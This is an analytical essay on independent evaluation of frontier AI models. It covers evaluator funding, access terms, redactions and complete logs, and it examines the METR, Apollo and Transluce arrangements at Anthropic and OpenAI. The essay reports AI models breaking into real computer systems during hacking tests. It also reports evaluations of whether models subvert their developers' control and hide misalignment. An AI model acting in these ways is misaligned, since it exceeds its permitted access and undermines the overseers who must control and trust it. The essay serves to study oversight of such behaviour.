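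Governments also have political reasons to prefer some results. They buy AI for their armed forces, compete with other countries to attract developers, and may fear blame for a disaster more than they value a useful product. The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business, which makes it an awkward place for a body that can keep American products off the market. A new government can also close an institute or change its priorities, and Founders Pledge cites this danger as one reason for its grants.

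Thurnherr and colleagues describe research on nine auditing systems in other industries, which found that public bodies were more involved where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. The researchers also warned that too much public involvement can make auditing less efficient. This supports having public evaluators test whether a model can help build weapons, since those tests may require secret information, and leaving more routine tests to private firms.

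### The case for letting developers pay

Developers profit from their models, so it is reasonable for them to pay for the testing. Most company audits work this way. Apollo's policy also spares evaluators from depending on the tastes of a few donors. On this view, regulators should accept that the developer pays and concentrate on punishing bad work.

Suppose an evaluator expects another $500,000 in profit if a lenient report keeps its client, but would lose $5 million in future profits if an oversight body caught the leniency and withdrew its accreditation. Leniency pays only if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the oversight body had one audit in three repeated, and the repeat audits exposed leniency half the time, the chance of being caught would be about 17 percent, enough to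 deter the evaluator.

This would work best for results that someone can reproduce, such as how many hacking tasks a model completes, as long as the developer keeps the tested version available. It would work less well for a judgment that a company's safeguards are adequate, because leniency is hard to prove and may be unintentional, as it may be with company auditors.

Liability also has limits, because an auditor is usually much smaller than the developer it audits and could go bankrupt over a single large claim. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, and suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would then have a stronger reason to want accurate evaluations before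 release, but they might still prefer that customers read more flattering ones.

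## Who controls access, test conditions and publication in AI evaluation

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A bucket shop's customers, by contrast, could check its prices against those of a market it did not control.

Once a closed AI model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, as Artificial Analysis and others do. But outside testers see only the public version, not the versions the company uses internally or the records of what those versions did. Researchers who probe models risk losing even this access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Open-weight models are the main exception, because outsiders can download and run them.

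Unlike a contract on New York's snowfall, which settles within a day or so, many safety claims have no settlement date. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe at 1 percent and a critic puts it at 10 percent. A year without a catastrophe would favour the developer's figure by only 1.1 to 1 (99 percent against 90), because both expected that outcome. Ten such years would favour it by 2.6 to 1, and by then the model would be long obsolete. Evaluators can test narrower claims directly, such as whether a model can complete a certain hacking task. For broader claims, they have to judge the developer's evidence, most of which only the developer holds.

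### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six evaluators received company hardware, office space and use of internal systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower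 rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Limits on publication |
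|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
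| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI sets the limits of each assessment. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest, even though OpenAI is the company being assessed.

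Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and it can publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The rule protects OpenAI from a report built on a misremembered conversation, but it also lets the company keep its own staff's testimony out of print. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

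Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions that OpenAI's managers fail to settle.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

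All these arrangements are voluntary. Transluce's published terms don't cover early termination, but OpenAI hardly needs such a clause in a six-week pilot because it can decline to renew. The two have agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access has no end date, but Anthropic made it unilaterally. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

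Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may not meet these criteria. It takes no payment, but its team depends on Anthropic for office space, hardware and free tokens.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes periodic reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report and had very different levels of access for each.

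Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the lower level of access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That section covers the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They began before the October announcement and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without interviews or tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes.

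Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They agreed mainly because of limits on what the models could do, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

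The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review corrects the overly favourable impression the public report gave, but readers cannot check the correction without seeing the omitted examples.

(The report also contains a short review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the family of models it assesses. That may be useful for catching errors, but it can hardly count as a second opinion.)

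METR had much more access for the section on automated research, which concerns AI speeding up the development of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

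METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which appears to be a doubling of the pace of research. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

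The figure of 1.97 is just under the threshold of 2, like a snow gauge reading of 7.9 inches on an 8-inch contract. The gap is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of research that finely. METR estimated a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, at about twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. As far as anyone has shown, nothing in the public statement was false. But by saying "not yet", the company told readers that it was below the threshold, when it had said in its private report that it might not be.

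Access of this kind also gave Anthropic more to redact, because it could remove any non-public information, which is most of what an embedded evaluator sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but Anthropic could also give it for withholding an embarrassing fact. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

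The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not cleanly isolate the effect of access. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both. Access made more difference to the reasons and caveats, which readers are least able to check.

### Showing that the tested model is the released one

Since the Llama 4 episode, Arena has made developers confirm in writing that the version it tests early is the one they will release. An evaluator could check this more reliably with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. If the model's parameters have the same hash during the test and on the company's servers after launch, they haven't changed. The company can share the hash without revealing anything about the model. But somebody independent has to calculate it on the live servers, and it doesn't cover the instructions,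 tools and filters that the company puts around the model.

Without a hash, the evaluator can repeat its tests on the public version, but this catches only large changes. If a model solves half of 400 tasks, its scores on two runs can differ by as much as 7 percentage points through chance alone.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A launch candidate is close to the released model, though a company can still change it before launch. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes tying every finding to a specific version, its uses and its surrounding systems, and requiring a reassessment when the developer deploys an update. This is sound in principle, but a company that updates a model every month would need twelve assessments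 a year. A less demanding rule might require a full assessment for a new model and a short set of repeat tests for each update.

Testing the same model that is released would still miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught several recent incidents, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains from demand for deeper ones, but the incidents at Anthropic described below support its argument.

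### Keeping the test questions outside

When evaluators write their own questions, a developer can't train on them beforehand. Evaluators already do this to some extent. OpenAI says its outside testing before the pilot was open-ended, with other teams applying their own methods. In the new pilot, Transluce can use some of its own tests.

Test questions are hard to keep secret after the first use. If the evaluator runs them on the developer's computers, the developer can record them, and only a promise then prevents it from training on them. OpenAI was in this position with FrontierMath. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but the developer would have to hand over parameters worth billions of dollars to a small nonprofit with weaker security. The practical compromise is to write new questions for each model, which takes the evaluator time and makes scores harder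 to compare across models.

Writing the test questions gives an evaluator only limited independence. In a 2025 exercise run by an international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues compared twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the computers, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the researchers classified the projects themselves, but their reasoning also applies to richer evaluators. They count free credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, and the same would be true of METR's free tokens.

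### Complete logs

American exchanges have to keep trading records. The closest equivalent in AI is a log of everything a model did, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves which logs to keep and who can see them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much can depend on who controls access. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed.

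Having to hand over its records to METR made Anthropic look again and find the fourth incident, though it might have found it later anyway. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

If each of the four incidents had taken up a single transcript, a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. An evaluator therefore needs to search the whole log with its own search terms, and needs a way to check that the log is complete. One way is for the software that runs the model to send a hash of each transcript to an outside body when the transcript is created. If a company later deleted a transcript, the outside body would still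 have a hash that matched nothing in the log. The outside body would learn the number of transcripts but not their contents.

Transluce will see "a large number" of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and METR can sample transcripts from one run at OpenAI, but neither gets a complete log. Full access could expose customers' data and developers' training methods, and evaluators would need much of a developer's computing power to search the logs.

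### Reporting every result, without a veto

A developer that can veto publication can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. Suppose it commissions ten reviews and blocks the three that turn out critical. Readers see only the seven favourable ones. If an outside register had listed all ten when they began, readers would at least know that three were missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

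Apollo has announced the four claims it will assess at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage subversion. It has promised two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't answer. Announcing the claims in advance is a partial safeguard, because anyone can ask why if the reports omit one. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, but not its findings on internal-only models. That omission leaves a larger gap, because readers won't learn whether the results for those models were better or worse.

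Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's work, and METR has previously used its freedom to criticise the company. In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Developers had more control over details in METR's assessment of four companies early in 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

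Some developer control over the timing of publication is reasonable, because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit before the developer fixes it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a disclosure period before publication. But a delay can also postpone a critical report until after a model's launch, when most customers decide whether to use it. A fixed limit, such as 60 days, followed by automatic publication would leave time for repairs without letting the developer choose the date.

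Secrecy also limits review within the evaluator. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and who made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but colleagues who might spot a mistake can't read the work.

### Writing down the conditions

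AEF-1, the standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

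Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. On its published terms, the pilot does well on access, since Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering). It does worse on freedom, because OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access and can request redactions. Whether six weeks is enough time depends on how much there is to find.

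In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed a similar form, the audit card, which would record who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, and what protected the process from interference. Both are forms of disclosure, which evaluators adopt easily because developers lose little by it. Apollo Research calls the right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

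Disclosure probably works better here than it did in the experiments on conflicted advisers, who exaggerated more after disclosing their conflicts. The evaluator is disclosing restrictions that someone else imposed, so disclosure doesn't give it an excuse to exaggerate. A developer that expects to read "OpenAI refused this request" in a public report also has a reason to grant the request. But a disclosure form can only record that an evaluator did not see the logs, and readers still have to decide how much to trust the rest of the report without them.

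### Who has to prove what

Critics can object that letting a developer release a model unless somebody shows it is dangerous puts the burden of proof on the public, and that evaluators working on the developer's terms are poorly equipped to meet it. A brief assessment that finds nothing may then improve the developer's reputation more than it improves safety.

How much a clean result should reassure readers depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the assessment would catch such a flaw 90 percent of the time, a clean result cuts that chance to about 2 percent. If it would catch the flaw only 30 percent of the time, a clean result cuts the chance only to about 15 percent. The headline "independent evaluators found no serious flaw" would be the same in both cases.

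An evaluation can put the burden of proof on the developer. In a safety case, the developer argues, with evidence, that a model is safe enough, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports that argument. Anthropic's risk reports work roughly like this, and OpenAI is giving Transluce documents from its own safety cases. The evaluator doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous and can instead find that the developer has not proved its case, as METR did in May.

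"Insufficient evidence" has to count as a proper finding, alongside "safe" and "unsafe", so that withholding evidence hurts the developer. Otherwise, an evaluator who was refused the logs must either pass the model or accuse the developer of something the evaluator can't prove, and most will pass the model.

The value of an evaluator's reply depends on what follows from its finding. METR can publish a finding that a report fails to support its conclusion, but it can't stop a release. The new American laws do little to change this. California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verifiers by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one, as *Key Institutional Considerations* points out. The yearly audits required by Illinois don't start until 2028. A rule that barred the release of the most capable models until an evaluator found the evidence sufficient would properly shift the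 burden of proof to developers.

Under such a rule, evaluators afraid of being blamed for a disaster would find the evidence insufficient too often, and a few dozen people could delay a whole industry. Developers would need a right of appeal and a list, published in advance, of the evidence they have to supply. The same paper proposes requiring verification only for high-risk uses, on the grounds that a model may need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails. That is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but it suits a hiring tool better than a model that might do its damage inside the company, before anyone has decided what to use it for.
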